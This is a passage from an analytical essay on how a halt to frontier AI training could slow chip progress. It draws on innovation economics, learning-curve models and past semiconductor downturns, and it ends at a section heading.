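The most successful case of government support for chips was the US government buying them in the early 1960s. Integrated circuits were then too expensive for ordinary electronics, but the government needed small, light computers for the Minuteman II missile and the Apollo spacecraft. The economist John Tilton collected figures for the American market in his 1971 history of the industry.

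| Year | US production | Average price | Military share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | $4 million | $50.00 | 100% |
| 1964 | $41 million | $18.50 | 85% |
| 1966 | $148 million | $5.05 | 53% |
| 1968 | $312 million | $2.33 | 37% |

The price fell by 95% in six years. As chips became cheaper, computer makers started buying them, and by 1968 the military was a minority customer even though it was spending nearly 30 times as much as in 1962. Its purchases from 1962 to 1968 totaled about $400 million, or roughly $4 billion in today's money.

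In principle a government could do the same in a halt, by buying accelerators for science, public services or safety research, but the purchases would now have to be much larger. Nvidia's data-center business takes in about $108 billion a quarter. If orders fell by 69%, a government would have to spend about $300 billion a year to replace them. The $50 billion that Congress appropriated for the CHIPS Act would cover two months of that spending.

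Military buyers were also paying for a product that nobody else could yet afford. AI chips already have commercial buyers, so government purchases would have to make up for lost demand instead of opening a new market. A government could do more with a small budget by ordering chips that don't exist yet, such as ones that need a packaging technology no company would otherwise develop. A guaranteed order would give Nvidia or TSMC a reason to do the research, unlike a grant for another 3 nm factory.

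### What SEMATECH did to research budgets

Fourteen American chip companies formed the research consortium SEMATECH in 1987, when they were losing customers to Japanese competitors. The Defense Department contributed about $100 million a year until 1996, and the members matched it. The consortium worked on manufacturing methods and later focused on helping American makers of chipmaking equipment.

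The economists Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow compared SEMATECH's members with other American chip companies and estimated that the consortium led its members to cut their own research spending by about $300 million a year, or 9%. They attribute the cut to members sharing results and no longer duplicating one another's work.

On this evidence, a dollar of public money doesn't add a dollar of research. But less spending did not necessarily mean less progress. In the 1990s, chipmakers shortened the time between process nodes from about three years to two, and the economist Kenneth Flamm partly credits the industry planning that SEMATECH organized. A similar consortium could be valuable in a halt, when companies would have less to spend and more reason to share research costs. The savings would probably be smaller now, because only a few companies still develop leading-edge processes and they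 already do some joint research at imec.

SEMATECH also showed that research money may not save a supplier that lacks customers. It paid to improve the lithography machines of GCA, an American company that had once led the market. The machines got better, but chipmakers had already turned to Nikon and Canon, and GCA's owner closed the company in 1993.

### Whether governments would keep paying

Much of today's public chip money is explicitly for AI. The US research office's July 2026 awards will support optical links, new kinds of memory and packaging. NIST, which runs the program, quoted one of its directors as saying the awards would help "to power next-generation AI capabilities". The European Commission is counting on new AI data centers to create demand for European chips.

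A government that halted frontier training would find such awards awkward to defend. If it was worried about a hardware overhang, funding better accelerators would make the problem worse. It could still justify factories as insurance against losing access to Taiwan, and better lithography as useful for every kind of chip. Funding for AI-specific parts would be the easiest to drop, but those parts would also lose the most private money in a halt. Under a run cap, AI would still be a growing industry, and a government would have less reason to change its funding.

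American research funding has been unreliable even without a halt. The Commerce Department awarded $7.4 billion to a nonprofit called Natcast to run a national research center, including a planned facility for extreme-ultraviolet lithography research. In August 2025 the department canceled the award, saying that the previous administration had set up Natcast illegally. Natcast laid off its entire staff the next month. In December the department also ended a $285 million award for manufacturing research because it did not fit the new administration's priorities.

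The packaging program did no better. Commerce awarded $100 million each to three projects in January 2025. It then stopped paying one recipient, which kept completing milestones without payment until February 2026 and then gave up. Commerce terminated a second award, and the third recipient had still received nothing by July. GAO estimates that at least two years of planning were lost through the changes to the national research center alone.

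Commerce has since made $900 million of new research awards and about $2 billion of preliminary awards. The preliminary awards are all for quantum computing, which won't make accelerators cheaper, and $250 million of the $900 million is for chips that survive harsh environments. The government now takes shares in companies in return for funding them. Its 9.9% stake in Intel was worth $8.9 billion when it was agreed and $44.6 billion by July 2026. The stake gives the government a financial reason to help Intel through a slump, but in the same deal the government dropped the factory milestones that Intel had not yet met.

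Chip research takes between three years and more than a decade to produce results, and the US program lost most of its awards within a year of a change of administration. A company planning for a long halt could reasonably count on Japanese or Chinese support, if it qualified for either, but it would be unwise to rely on an American research grant to hire engineers.

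## What economics says about demand and innovation in chips

If other customers and governments replaced only part of the money from AI, the pace of chip progress would depend on how closely innovation follows demand. Economists have argued about this since the 1960s. On the demand-pull view, companies invent what buyers will pay for, so they invent less when sales fall. On the technology-push view, invention depends mainly on what science and engineering have made possible. RobertM's argument about overhangs relies on the demand-pull view. Belrose's trend line, which continues at the same rate through a halt, fits the technology-push view more easily.

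### Schmookler's railroads

Jacob Schmookler's *Changes in Industry and in the State of Knowledge* (1962) compared about a century of American railroad patents with railroad stock prices and investment. All three rose and fell together. Stock prices peaked in 1908, investment in 1911 and patents in 1912, then all declined for decades as cars and trucks took over. Patents usually changed direction one to three years after investment. Since the Patent Office took a year or two to grant a patent, inventive activity had probably shifted at about the same time as investment.

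The pattern could also mean that new inventions caused the investment. To check, Schmookler used a list of about 250 important railroad inventions and settled doubtful dates in favor of the inventions coming first. Even so, important inventions led investment at six turning points, followed it at six and coincided with it at two.

Schmookler's explanation applies well to chip companies. An improvement costs about the same to develop however many chips a company sells, but it earns more if the company sells more. Nvidia's data-center business takes in about $430 billion a year at its latest rate. An improvement that raised those sales by 1% would earn about $3.2 billion a year after production costs, so a $2 billion project would pay for itself in under eight months. If sales were 69% lower, the project would take two years to pay for itself. Nvidia would probably still fund it, but would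 drop other projects with smaller returns.

Schmookler thought the same reasoning explained why many companies set research budgets at a fixed percentage of sales. In *Economic Sources of Inventive Activity* (1962), he concluded that markets allocate inventors' efforts somewhat as they do other resources, and that technology tends to lag behind demand.

### How far the evidence for demand-pull holds up

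F. M. Scherer repeated the test on a wider range of industries in *Demand-Pull and Technological Invention* (1982). He sorted patents issued to 443 large US companies in 1976 and 1977 by the industry that would use each invention. Industries that invested more got more inventions for their equipment, but not in proportion. The elasticity was 0.69, so an industry with half the investment got about 38% fewer inventions. For new materials the elasticity was 0.44, so an industry that bought half as much material got about 26% fewer.

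Accelerators are equipment, so the stronger relationship is the relevant one. It is also close to the pattern in chip companies' accounts, where research spending grew about two-thirds as fast as revenue in 2025. But Scherer compared different industries at one time, rather than following one industry as it lost its customers.

The type of technology mattered even more than sales. Sales alone explained 24% of the variation in the number of patents across industries, and adding the type of technology raised this to 81%. An extra dollar of sales went with about eight times as many patents in electronics as in mechanical industries. Demand seems to produce many inventions only where engineers have plenty left to discover.

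Mowery and Rosenberg (1979), in *The influence of market demand upon innovation*, made a more basic criticism. They reviewed studies that had found market demand to be the main influence on innovation, and judged many of the conclusions invalid. Economists define demand as how much people would buy at each price, but the studies used the word so broadly that it covered many other influences. If demand includes any need that a product meets, it explains every successful product, because people only buy products that meet some need.

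Accelerator sales rose after 2022 partly because demand rose: buyers wanted more computing at any given price. Supply also improved, so each dollar bought more computing. The sales figures don't separate the two effects. A halt would more clearly be a change in demand, because developers would want fewer chips at every price.

Mowery and Rosenberg thought that demand and supply were both crucial. In *Technological paradigms and technological trajectories* (1982), the economist Giovanni Dosi offered a way to combine them. Engineers in a field share a set of problems, methods and standards, which Dosi calls a technological paradigm. It leads them to improve their products in the same few directions for decades, and he calls such a path a trajectory. *Technical Change and Industrial Dynamics as Evolutionary Processes* (Dosi and Nelson, 2009) describes how chip engineers look for ways to shrink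 circuits, build machines that can print them and design better logic to put on them. Buyers influence how much effort goes into this work and which features get priority, but they can't make engineers find something the paradigm doesn't offer.

Dosi and Nelson also cite a review by the economist Christopher Freeman, who found that most innovations credited to demand were fairly small improvements along established trajectories. New fields such as synthetic materials and drugs often showed the opposite pattern in their early years. This weakens Schmookler's theory as a general account of invention but makes it more relevant to a halt, because most chip progress is improvement along an established trajectory. Kim and Lee found a similar pattern in the market for ordinary memory (DRAM), where technology-push was the stronger influence in the early stages and demand-pull became stronger later.

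| Account | What it predicts if orders for AI chips fell |
|---|---|
| Demand-pull | Companies soon do less research on AI chips and move engineers to products that still sell |
| Technology-push | Research continues as long as engineers have promising ideas and money to pursue them |
| Dosi's paradigms | Chips keep improving in familiar ways, but more slowly and more to suit the remaining buyers |

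In his later work, Schmookler found that when cars and tractors replaced horses, patents for motor vehicles rose and patents for horseshoes fell. In a halt, engineers who now work on taller stacks of high-bandwidth memory could similarly move to memory for phones. Designers who stayed with AI would concentrate on what inference customers wanted, such as memory bandwidth, and their work would do less for future training runs.

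### Moore's law and Wright's law

Moore's law originally described the number of transistors on a chip. Economists also use the name for any cost that falls by a steady percentage each year:

c(t) = c0 · exp(−m·t)

Here *c0* is the cost at the start, *m* is the rate of decline and *t* is the number of years. The formula has no term for orders, so a halt would not change the cost it gives.

Wright's law, also called the learning curve, goes back to Theodore Wright's 1936 study of aircraft production. In this formula cost depends on *x*, the total output so far, measured relative to output at the start:

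c = c0 · x^(−b)

If *b* is 0.32, cost falls by 20% each time cumulative output doubles. A halt would slow the fall in cost because each doubling would take longer.

These look like very different theories, but they give the same answer when output grows steadily. If cumulative output grows at a rate *g*, then x = exp(g·t), and Wright's law becomes:

c = c0 · exp(−b·g·t)

This is Moore's law with m = b·g, so a smooth fall in cost and a smooth rise in output aren't enough to tell which formula is right.

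Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested the formulas on 62 technologies, including transistors, solar panels and beer. They fitted each formula to the early years and used it to predict later costs. Wright's law did best, with Moore's law close behind. Output had grown roughly exponentially in almost every case, and the measured *b* was close to m/g, as the algebra predicts. The data had too few exceptions to exponential growth to tell the two laws apart.

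Uneven yearly output helps less than one might expect in telling Wright's law from Moore's law, because cumulative output is a running total and so is much smoother. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) shows that, even if Wright's law is true, it predicts much better than Moore's law only when the growth of cumulative output fluctuates a lot.

A long halt would cause such a fluctuation. Suppose the output of AI computing had been doubling every year while price-performance rose 30% a year. By Wright's law, each doubling of cumulative output would then raise price-performance by 30%. The table shows what each law predicts if output suddenly stops growing or falls by half.

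| Law and output after the halt begins | Gain in the first year | Gain in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Moore's law, any output | 30% | 13.8× |
| Wright's law, output keeps doubling | 30% | 13.8× |
| Wright's law, output stays at its last level | 17% | 2.0× |
| Wright's law, output falls by half and stays there | 9% | 1.6× |

The slowdown is so severe because output had been growing so fast. When output doubles every year, the latest year accounts for half of everything ever made. If output then stays at that level, the first year adds 50% to the total, but the tenth adds only 9%.

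Annual output may itself affect cost. Nagy and colleagues tested a third formula, based on economies of scale, in which cost depends on how much companies make in a year. Under that formula, a fall in orders would make chips *more* expensive, since a foundry would spread the cost of its factories over fewer wafers. The formula did worse than the others at short-range prediction but not much worse overall, so scale probably has some effect. Annual output rarely fell much in their data, so they couldn't test what happens when it does.

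Wright's law also doesn't specify which output counts as experience. If foundries learn from every leading-edge wafer they process, losing AI customers would hardly matter, because other customers buy most of those wafers. Memory makers, however, would lose nearly all of their practice with high-bandwidth memory if they can learn to stack it only by stacking it. Under these assumptions, if Wright's law holds, the effect would be small for transistors and very large for high-bandwidth memory.

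### Learning in memory factories

Falling costs can raise output, because cheaper products sell better, so the link between output and cost doesn't prove that output lowers cost. Researchers have tried to separate the two effects in several industries, including memory chips.

Irwin and Klenow (1994), in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, used each company's quarterly shipments of seven generations of DRAM from 1974 to 1992. They estimated that costs fell by about 20% with each doubling of cumulative output. A company learned three times as much from making an extra chip itself as from another company making one, and it learned as much from foreign companies as from domestic ones.

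Most of this learning raises the yield. Early in a product's life, as many as 90% of the chips can be faulty, and experience can bring that below 10%. Going from 10% working chips to 90% cuts the cost of each good chip by a factor of nine. At a 20% learning rate, that takes about ten doublings of output. But a company can't repeat that gain with the same product, because the yield can't go above 100%. To keep reducing costs, it has to develop a new generation.

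Irwin and Klenow found that little of the learning carried over from one generation to the next. The carryover was marginally significant for two of the seven generations and not significant for the other five. If that is still true, lost production experience would mostly hurt the generation in production when the halt began. A company that made little high-bandwidth memory in 2028 would have higher costs that year but would not be much worse at starting production of the next generation in 2030.

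These results apply most directly to high-bandwidth memory, which is stacked DRAM, and less to the price of a whole accelerator. In Epoch AI's data, that price hardly changes after launch, so if yields improve after launch, the seller keeps the savings.

Later research suggests that production volume matters less. *Learning by Doing and Multiproduction Effects Over the Life Cycle* also uses company data on DRAM, and finds smaller learning effects after accounting for companies making several generations at once. It also finds that learning is strongest early in a product's life. *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* concludes that costs fall because engineers deliberately work on improving yields, not simply because the factory has made more chips. A company that kept those engineers through a halt could therefore keep learning while making fewer wafers,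 though probably more slowly.

### Production in the Second World War

Wartime production was a better experiment for economists, because armies ordered weapons based on need rather than price. In *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020) collected 152 monthly series on the labor needed to build American ships, aircraft and vehicles, along with cost data for more than 500 military products. Because output rose very quickly and then leveled off or fell, cumulative output didn't move in step with time, and the researchers could estimate a separate effect for each.

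Lafond and colleagues attribute about half of the fall in costs to experience and half to a time trend that did not depend on how much the factories had produced. For example, Ford's production of the M-20 armored car peaked at about 400 a month in September 1943 and was far lower by the next spring, but the labor needed for each car kept falling. They also cite a study of a Boeing bomber plant where productivity stopped rising when production slowed, although they didn't find that pattern across their own data.

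If AI chips followed the wartime average and experience stopped building up completely, price-performance would still grow by about 14% a year instead of 30%. This is a middle case between Moore's law and Wright's law, not a forecast for chips. Lafond and colleagues found that the effect of experience varied greatly between products, and most of their monthly data measure labor, whereas chipmaking's main costs are machines, materials and research.

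The time trend is also hard to apply to chips because it combines improvements that a halt would affect differently. It includes any improvement that doesn't depend on a product's own output, such as better machine tools from another industry. Phone buyers help pay for better transistors, which also improve accelerators, and that progress could continue in a halt. But AI sales pay for some of the research behind accelerators' steady improvement, so a trend that seems to depend only on time could still stop if the companies behind it ran out of money or interest.

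### New drugs and PC processors

Two other studies looked at what companies choose to develop rather than how cheaply they can make it. *Market Size in Innovation*, by Daron Acemoglu and Joshua Linn (2004), examined new drugs in the United States between 1970 and 2000. As the baby boomers grew older, the market grew for drugs that middle-aged people use and shrank for drugs that younger people use. Drug research hadn't caused those changes, so any link between the two had to come from the market's effect on research. Acemoglu and Linn estimated that a 1% larger potential market led to about 4% more new non-generic drugs.

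That is a much stronger response than Scherer's, but it can't hold for large changes in market size, because it would imply that halving the market cuts the number of new drugs by 94%. Acemoglu and Linn also counted new products, not how good they were, while accelerator progress comes mainly from a few companies releasing better generations of chips. Their result may be a better guide to how many companies would design AI chips than to how fast the chips would improve. In a smaller market, startups and cloud companies with small chip programs would have the least reason to continue, while Nvidia would still have a large business to defend.

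Ronald Goettler and Brett Gordon (2011) studied a market much more like that for accelerators in *Does AMD Spur Intel to Innovate More?* They built a model in which Intel and AMD chose prices and research spending while PC owners decided when to upgrade, and fitted it to data from 1993 to 2004. They simulated the market without AMD and found that Intel would have improved its processors 4.2% faster, though its higher prices would have cost consumers $12 billion a year.

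Intel would have kept innovating without AMD because processors last for years, and customers would only replace theirs with something clearly better. Without AMD, Intel could also have charged more for each improvement. Nvidia would face the same problem in a halt because its customers would have spare chips from canceled research. Even if Google and AMD stopped competing, Nvidia would need to offer something much better to sell those customers more chips. The simulated effect of removing AMD is small, so losing a rival might not speed up or slow down progress much.

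The incentive to upgrade may be weaker in data centers than it was for PCs, whose owners often needed a faster processor to run new software. Electricity costs little compared with an AI chip, so saving power would rarely justify replacing one that still worked. Upgrades would make most sense for companies that needed more computing but had run out of power or space. Goettler and Gordon also simulated the removal of a seller, not the loss of buyers that a halt would cause, so their result can't be used to estimate how much a halt would reduce research.

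### Why constant research effort isn't enough

Progress could slow even if no chip company cut its research budget. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) found that keeping chip density doubling at about the same rate, as Moore's law describes, now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Each researcher therefore contributes far less to that growth.

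One way to write this is:

g = θ · R · A^(−β)

In this equation *g* is the growth rate of the technology (in Wright's law it is the growth rate of output), *R* is research effort, *A* is the level of the technology, and *θ* is a constant. Research productivity, the growth rate per unit of effort, is g/R = θ · A^(−β). If *β* is above zero, each doubling of density makes the next one harder, whereas if it were zero, the same number of researchers could keep doubling density forever.

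The data on chips imply a *β* of about 0.2. Research productivity in the industry has fallen by about 6.8% a year, according to The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017). Doubling every two years is a continuous growth rate of about 35% a year. Productivity falls at *β* times the growth rate, so *β* is 6.8 divided by 35, or about 0.19.

Research effort therefore has to grow by about 7% a year to keep density doubling every two years. If effort stays constant instead, progress slows gradually:

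A(t) = A(0) · (1 + β·g0·t)^(1/β)

Here *g0* is the growth rate when effort stops growing. The table uses a *β* of 0.2 and starts with a doubling time of two years.

| Years of constant effort | Doubling time by then | Total gain | Gain if effort had kept growing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.7 years | 4.4× | 5.7× |
| 10 | 3.4 years | 14× | 32× |
| 20 | 4.8 years | 77× | 1,024× |

A cut in effort would have a faster effect. In the equation, halving *R* immediately halves the growth rate, but in practice lead times for designs and process nodes would delay the result by years.

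Chip companies could probably afford their present research without AI, but this equation implies that the same amount of research would not be enough to keep up the present pace. The remaining customers would also have to pay for growth in research, and their spending might not cover it if the market had stopped growing.

During the boom, though, research spending has grown quickly, by about 14% a year at TSMC and 36% at Nvidia from 2022 to 2025. After adjusting for inflation and higher salaries, that growth is probably still well above 7%. Much of the resulting work hasn't reached buyers yet. If budgets stopped growing for a few years, progress might therefore slow towards its old rate before falling below it.

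Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects to the idea that research is getting "harder". Chips are now tens of millions of times as dense as in the early 1970s, so each doubling is a much larger step than the first, and it's unsurprising that it takes more people. This is a fair point about the wording, but it doesn't change the prediction. If *β* were 1, constant effort would add the same number of transistors each year. At 0.2, the number added rises each year, but density still grows by a smaller percentage each year.

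The estimate of *β* also applies only to transistor density. Other sources of progress in AI chips could run out more suddenly, as smaller number formats probably will. And the chip industry's research effort grew through most of the period, so the data show the spending needed to keep up the pace but not, directly, what happens when spending stops growing.

### Industry roadmaps

Another explanation for the steady pace is that the industry planned it. From the early 1990s until 2016, chip companies and their suppliers published shared roadmaps of what each future generation of chips would need and when. A new process node needs new lithography machines, chemicals and test equipment at about the same time. A toolmaker has no buyers if it finishes years early and loses the sale to a rival if it finishes late, so a common schedule helps by telling each company when to be ready.

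Dosi and Nelson argue that a shared view of where technology is going makes companies and engineers feel less uncertain about the future. That view can be partly self-fulfilling, because each company invests to meet the date it expects the others to meet. Flamm's work on the 1990s supports the idea that planning can change the pace of progress. It also offers a reason why Moore's law, whose only variable is time, has predicted chip progress so well.

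In a short halt, a shared schedule would help keep research going, since no company would want to be the one that wasn't ready. But roadmaps only coordinated spending, and sales funded it. If several companies doubted that customers would return, each would have less reason to meet the next date, and the schedule could slip for all of them.

The chip industry no longer has the kind of shared roadmap it once had. Suppliers and chip designers plan largely around TSMC's announced dates for its nodes, so if TSMC stretched out its schedule, most of them would have to adjust their plans.

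## What happened when demand for chips fell before

The chip industry has lost a large share of its sales several times. These slumps are the closest precedents for a halt, but they are imperfect ones because each was mostly over within a year or two and companies expected their customers to return. The table shows how much sales and spending fell in three bad years.

| Year | Chip sales | Research and development | Factories and machines |
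|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | −32% | −10% | −41% (equipment sales) |
| 2009 | −9% | −10% | −48% (forecast of capital expenditure) |
| 2019 | −12% | −1% | – |

Since the 1980s, chip companies worldwide have cut research spending in only two years, 2002 and 2009. In 2002 they cut it by 1%. Research spending usually falls less than sales, but in 2009 it fell by about as much. The research figures come from IC Insights' *Industry R&D Spending To Rise 9% After Hitting Record in 2021* (2022).

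### The 2001 crash

World chip sales fell from $204.4 billion in 2000 to $139.0 billion in 2001, when the dot-com boom collapsed during a wider downturn. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *2021 Factbook* (2021) and *2025 Factbook* (2025) list these totals. Sales didn't pass their 2000 level until 2004.

Toolmakers suffered more than chipmakers. Equipment sales fell by 41%, according to Electronics Online's *Chip equipment sales fall*. In Taiwan, home of the largest foundries, equipment sales dropped from $9.3 billion to $3.2 billion (Semiconductor Digest, 2002).

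Worldwide, chip companies' research spending fell during the downturn of 2001 and 2002, but the technology leaders cut less than most. Intel reduced its research spending by about 3% while its revenue fell by about a fifth, and it spent more on factories than the year before. American companies spent a larger share of their sales on research in 2001 and 2002, which the Semiconductor Industry Association, a lobbying group for chip companies, attributes to the industry's commitment to the future. But that share rises whenever sales fall faster than research spending.

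*Shifting Trends in Semiconductor Prices and the Pace of Technological Progress* (Aizcorbe, Oliner and Sichel, 2006) examined what happened next. It used price indexes that adjust for quality, so a falling index means buyers get more for each dollar. The table converts its results into yearly growth in value per dollar.

| Type of chip | Before 1994 | 1994–2001 | 2001–2004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All integrated circuits | 29% | 89% | 39% |
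| Processors | 43% | 171% | 68% |
| Memory (DRAM) | 40% | 93% | 12% |

Chip technology kept improving at about the same pace through the crash, although someone looking only at prices would conclude that progress had slowed badly. From 1995 to 2001, the industry took 2.2 years to shrink a chip's smallest features by 30%, and from 2001 to 2005 it took 2.1 years. The cost of making a transistor on Intel's most advanced chips fell by about 35% a year both before and after the crash.

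Much of the difference came from profit margins. Margins were unusually low in 2001 and then recovered, so buyers got a large discount during the crash and smaller gains afterwards. Overheads and changes in the mix of products probably explain some of the rest. Aizcorbe and colleagues can't say exactly how much each contributed, because the estimates change if they split the data at 2000 instead of 2001.

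A node takes about six years to develop, so cuts made in 2001 might not have delayed new nodes until around 2007. They don't seem to have caused a delay then either. Flamm (2021), in *Measuring Moore's Law*, finds that Intel introduced a new node every two years from 2002 to 2014.

The 2001 crash was about as large as the fall in chip demand that a full research halt would cause. In the central case, spending on AI chips would fall by nearly 30% in the first year after a halt, compared with the year before. In 2001, research spending fell about a third as fast as sales. If Nvidia's research spending followed that ratio, it would end up 20% below plan, rather than the 43% implied by the ratio from the boom years.

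That is probably too mild, because the 2001 figures measure changes from the year before rather than from what companies had planned. If companies had planned to increase both sales and research spending by 10%, then research spending was 18% below plan and sales were 38% below. By that ratio, Nvidia's research budget would be about 30% below plan.

### The recession of 2008 and 2009

The next slump was sudden but brief. In December 2008, monthly chip sales were 22% lower than a year earlier, according to the Semiconductor Industry Association's *Global Semiconductor Sales Fell by 2.8 Percent in 2008* (2009). By December 2009, they had returned to their December 2007 level. Sales for all of 2009 were $226.3 billion, according to the association's *Global Chip Sales Decline In 2009* (2010).

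In 2009, chip companies cut research spending by the same proportion as their sales fell. Design & Reuse's *Semiconductor R&D Spending Rises 7% Despite Weak Market* (2013) puts research at 17.5% of sales in both 2008 and 2009. Companies cut spending on factories far more. The research firm Gartner forecast in 2009 that capital spending would fall 47.9% that year, to $22.9 billion (*Worldwide semiconductor industry capital spending will decline by 47.9 percent*).

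Chipmakers postponed most of these purchases rather than cancelling them. Equipment sales rose from $15.9 billion in 2009 to $39.5 billion in 2010, according to SEMI (2011), the toolmakers' trade association. Intel also introduced its next three nodes on time, in 2010, 2012 and 2014.

Intel's 10 nm node was years late, mainly for technical reasons. By 2017, Intel did not expect to ship its next 10 nm processors before late 2019. A lack of money is an unlikely cause, although the timing would fit a six-year lag after the research cuts of 2009. Intel was spending 20% of its sales on research by 2012. The 2009 cuts also affected the whole industry, yet TSMC's comparable 7 nm chips were in iPhones by 2018.

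### The 2023 memory downturn

Memory makers had a much deeper slump in 2023, after PC and phone makers bought more chips during the pandemic than they needed. Micron's revenue halved, from $30.8 billion in fiscal 2022 to $15.5 billion in fiscal 2023. In Micron's *Fiscal Q1 2023 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2022), its chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, called the imbalance between supply and demand the most severe in 13 years.

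Micron kept its research spending at about $3.1 billion. But it started about 20% fewer wafers and cut its spending on chipmaking equipment by more than half, DIGITIMES reported.

Micron kept its research budget steady but still delayed new technology. It slowed production on its newest DRAM node and put off the next one, its first to use extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, until 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Micron Delays EUV RAM to 2025, Lays Off 10% of Workforce*. It also delayed its next generation of flash memory. A new node puts more memory on each wafer, and Micron already had more than it could sell. The first samples from the EUV node shipped in February 2025, about a year later than Micron had planned.

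This is the clearest case of weak demand delaying a new chip technology. The effect came sooner than you would expect from research lead times, because Micron delayed a node already in late development. If frontier training were halted, makers of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) could do the same.

In 2009, by contrast, memory makers increased their output, measured in bits, by 21% even though some prices fell by as much as 75%, according to SemiAnalysis. In 2023 Micron expected its own DRAM output to shrink. By then Micron, Samsung and SK Hynix made nearly all the world's DRAM, and three companies can hold back supply more easily than the larger group that competed in 2009. With fewer competitors, discounts will probably also be smaller in the next slump.

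According to SEMI (2024), worldwide sales of chipmaking equipment fell only slightly in the 2023 downturn, to $106.3 billion. Sales to South Korea fell by 7%, but sales to China rose by 29% to $36.6 billion. China's chip funding could support toolmakers in a similar way during a halt, within the limits of export controls.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) also escaped the downturn, because AI orders were growing quickly while demand for ordinary memory was weak. SK Hynix started mass production of a new generation, HBM3E, in March 2024. A halt would reverse this, making AI demand weaker than demand for ordinary memory.

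### How a long halt would differ

Companies had good reason to continue their research during these slumps. Memory sales rose by 79% in 2024, and a company that had stopped developing new products in 2023 would have missed much of that recovery. None of these slumps shows what companies would do if they expected demand to stay low for a decade.

AI also dominates chip demand more than any earlier use did. In the Semiconductor Industry Association's categories, which don't list AI separately, the largest end use accounted for 32% of chip sales in 2020 and 35% in 2024. Total sales were $630.5 billion in 2024 and are projected to reach $1.5 trillion in 2026, according to IPMI's *Chips see historic growth amid intensifying global competition* (2026).

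If AI accounted for all the growth since 2023, it would make up about 65% of this year's sales. That is probably too high, because the memory shortage has raised prices for every buyer, but a share of around half is plausible. In 2001 many kinds of customer bought less at once, but none of them left the market. Markets that stayed weak for years are a better comparison for a long halt than 2001.

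### Optical networking after the telecom bust

In the late 1990s, telephone and internet companies laid far more optical fiber than they needed. When their funding dried up in 2001, only a few percent of that fiber was in use, and orders for new equipment collapsed.

Revenue at JDS Uniphase, the largest maker of optical components, fell almost 80%, from $3.2 billion in fiscal 2001 to less than $700 million in fiscal 2003. The company roughly halved its research spending over the same two years, so research fell about two-thirds as fast as revenue, close to the ratio during the AI boom. This is only one company, but it lost most of its market, as a specialized AI chip designer might in a halt.

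Progress in fiber-optic transmission slowed. Equipment makers showed systems that sent 40 gigabits per second on each wavelength of light around 2001, but network operators didn't install many until about 2007. Bell Labs engineers estimated that the capacity of a fiber roughly doubled each year in the 1990s, then grew by only about 20% a year.

Much of the delay in installing the new systems came from weak demand, since operators could spend less by switching on fiber they already owned. AI companies could similarly reassign spare chips during a halt.

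But the slowdown in capacity growth also had a technical cause. In the 1990s, engineers had increased capacity largely by adding wavelengths, and by about 2002 they had nearly filled the range that standard amplifiers could handle. After that they had to fit more data into each wavelength, which is harder. The next large advance, 100-gigabit-per-second receivers, arrived around 2010 and depended on fast digital chips that didn't exist in 2001. Even if operators had kept buying, progress would probably have slowed, though perhaps not by as much.

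### Desktop processors

Flamm's data suggest that neither shrinking PC sales nor weak competition from AMD was the main cause of the slow improvement of desktop processors in the 2010s, though people often blame both. He measured how quickly Intel's desktop processors improved on standard tests that run one program at a time.

| Period | Yearly gain, general programs | Yearly gain, scientific programs | PC sales | AMD |
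|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1995–2000 | 58% | 64% | Growing fast | Competitive from 1999 |
| 2000–2004 | 33% | 34% | Growing after a dip in 2001 | Strong from 2003 |
| 2005–2012 | 17% | 25% | Growing until 2011 | Strong, then weak |
| 2013–2016 | 17% | 24% | Shrinking | Weak |

Most of the slowdown came while PC sales were growing and AMD was at its strongest. When both weakened, the rate of improvement hardly changed. The main obstacle was heat. After Dennard scaling ended, Intel could no longer keep raising clock speeds, so it added more processor cores, which many programs can't use well. AI chips have largely avoided this problem because a neural network's arithmetic is easy to divide among thousands of small processors.

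Competition did affect what buyers got for their money. Intel's mainstream desktop processors had at most four cores for about ten years. In March 2017, AMD released a desktop processor with eight. By October, Intel was selling a six-core chip for $359, $20 more than its best four-core model had cost in January. Both Intel chips used versions of the same 14 nm process, so Intel could probably have offered six cores earlier. This history fits poorly with Goettler and Gordon's simulation, in which Intel improved its processors slightly faster without AMD.

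Economists disagree about how quickly price-performance rose in these years. Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2017) estimate that quality-adjusted processor prices fell by 42% a year from 2009 to 2013, while the official index fell by only 6% a year. Their estimate implies that performance per dollar grew by 72% a year. Flamm argues that results like theirs most likely come from leaving important chip features out of the statistical model.

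Flamm's view seems more plausible for desktop chips. Performance rose by at most about 25% a year, and Intel's best mainstream processors cost over $300 throughout the period, so performance per dollar could hardly have grown by 72%.

### Larger wafers that never arrived

A foundry can cut its costs by processing more chips at once on a larger wafer. Chipmakers moved to wafers 300 mm across around 2002, and in 2005 Intel expected to adopt 450 mm wafers, which have 2.25 times the area, at its 22 nm node. Intel was still using 300 mm wafers when that node arrived in 2012, and no chipmaker has switched to 450 mm wafers since.

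Without larger wafers, Intel's cost of processing each square millimeter of silicon rose 2.5-fold between 2002 and 2014, but its transistors shrank so much that each still became about nine times cheaper to make. If 450 mm wafers had cut the cost per square millimeter by a quarter, the one-time saving would have equaled less than two years of progress at Intel's rate.

Several problems together stopped the project. Toolmakers would have had to redesign nearly every machine. Many complained that they had never earned back what they spent on the move to 300 mm, which coincided with the 2001 crash. Only a few companies were large enough to use the new machines, and each would have needed fewer machines.

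Demand also weakened. ASML stopped its work on 450 mm wafers in late 2013, and two months later Intel decided to leave a newly built Arizona factory empty because PC sales were poor. Chiang Shang-yi, who had led TSMC's research, later said TSMC had backed away from the larger wafers because they would have helped Intel and Samsung more than TSMC.

This case suggests that a halt would most threaten technologies that the whole industry has to adopt together. A chip designer can continue developing a new product alone, but toolmakers won't build machines for a wafer size that their customers may never use.

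### GlobalFoundries and the cost of new nodes

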